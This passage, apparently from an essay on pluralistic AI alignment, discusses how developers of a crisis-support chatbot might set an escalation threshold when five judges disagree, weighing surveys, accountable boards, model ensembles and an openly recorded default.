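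It is feasible to run a broader survey than OpenAI's, in which everyone had to read English. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied the preferences of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries.

The developers could also ask an accountable body to choose, such as a health regulator or the crisis service's board. Governments already do something similar when they set discount rates for public projects. A board wouldn't necessarily know more about *r* than the five judges do, but it can explain its choice in public, hear complaints and change its mind. The developers could show it the three policies with the judges' reasons for and against each. But a board has its own interests. If it pays the responders, for example, it may prefer a low *r* because that is cheaper.

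### The system still has to act

The most serious objection to keeping several targets is that a general-purpose system must still act in each case. If someone writes to the chatbot and the chance of a crisis is 10%, the chatbot either alerts a responder or doesn't. Alerting one implies that *r* is at least 9, and not alerting one implies that it is at most 9. On this view, developers who keep five targets have only hidden their choice in whatever rule they use to pick between them. Gordon's group accepts that a choice is unavoidable, since no classifier can make every user happy.

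Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of models trained on different rewards. The system can get a reply from each model, then show the user several replies or combine them into one. It can use the model that best fits a preference the user has stated. Or it can pick a model at random according to the weights, so that the replies reflect the judges' split over many requests.

These approaches work reasonably well for advice. Someone who asks whether to tell their employer about a breakdown might benefit from reading two answers. But the approaches don't settle what a chatbot should do when a user may be in danger at three in the morning. The chatbot can't both escalate and hold back, the user may not have stated a preference, and choosing at random would treat two people in equal danger differently.

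The objection therefore seems right: the chatbot needs a default for the disputed cases. But the developers can choose that default openly and keep each judge's target on record. They can then see which judges the default overrules, and change it without questioning the judges again. For example, if the default is *r* = 14, the chatbot holds back in 600 conversations a day that each have a 5% chance of being a crisis. About 30 of these are crises, and the developers would know that two of their five judges would have escalated all of them.
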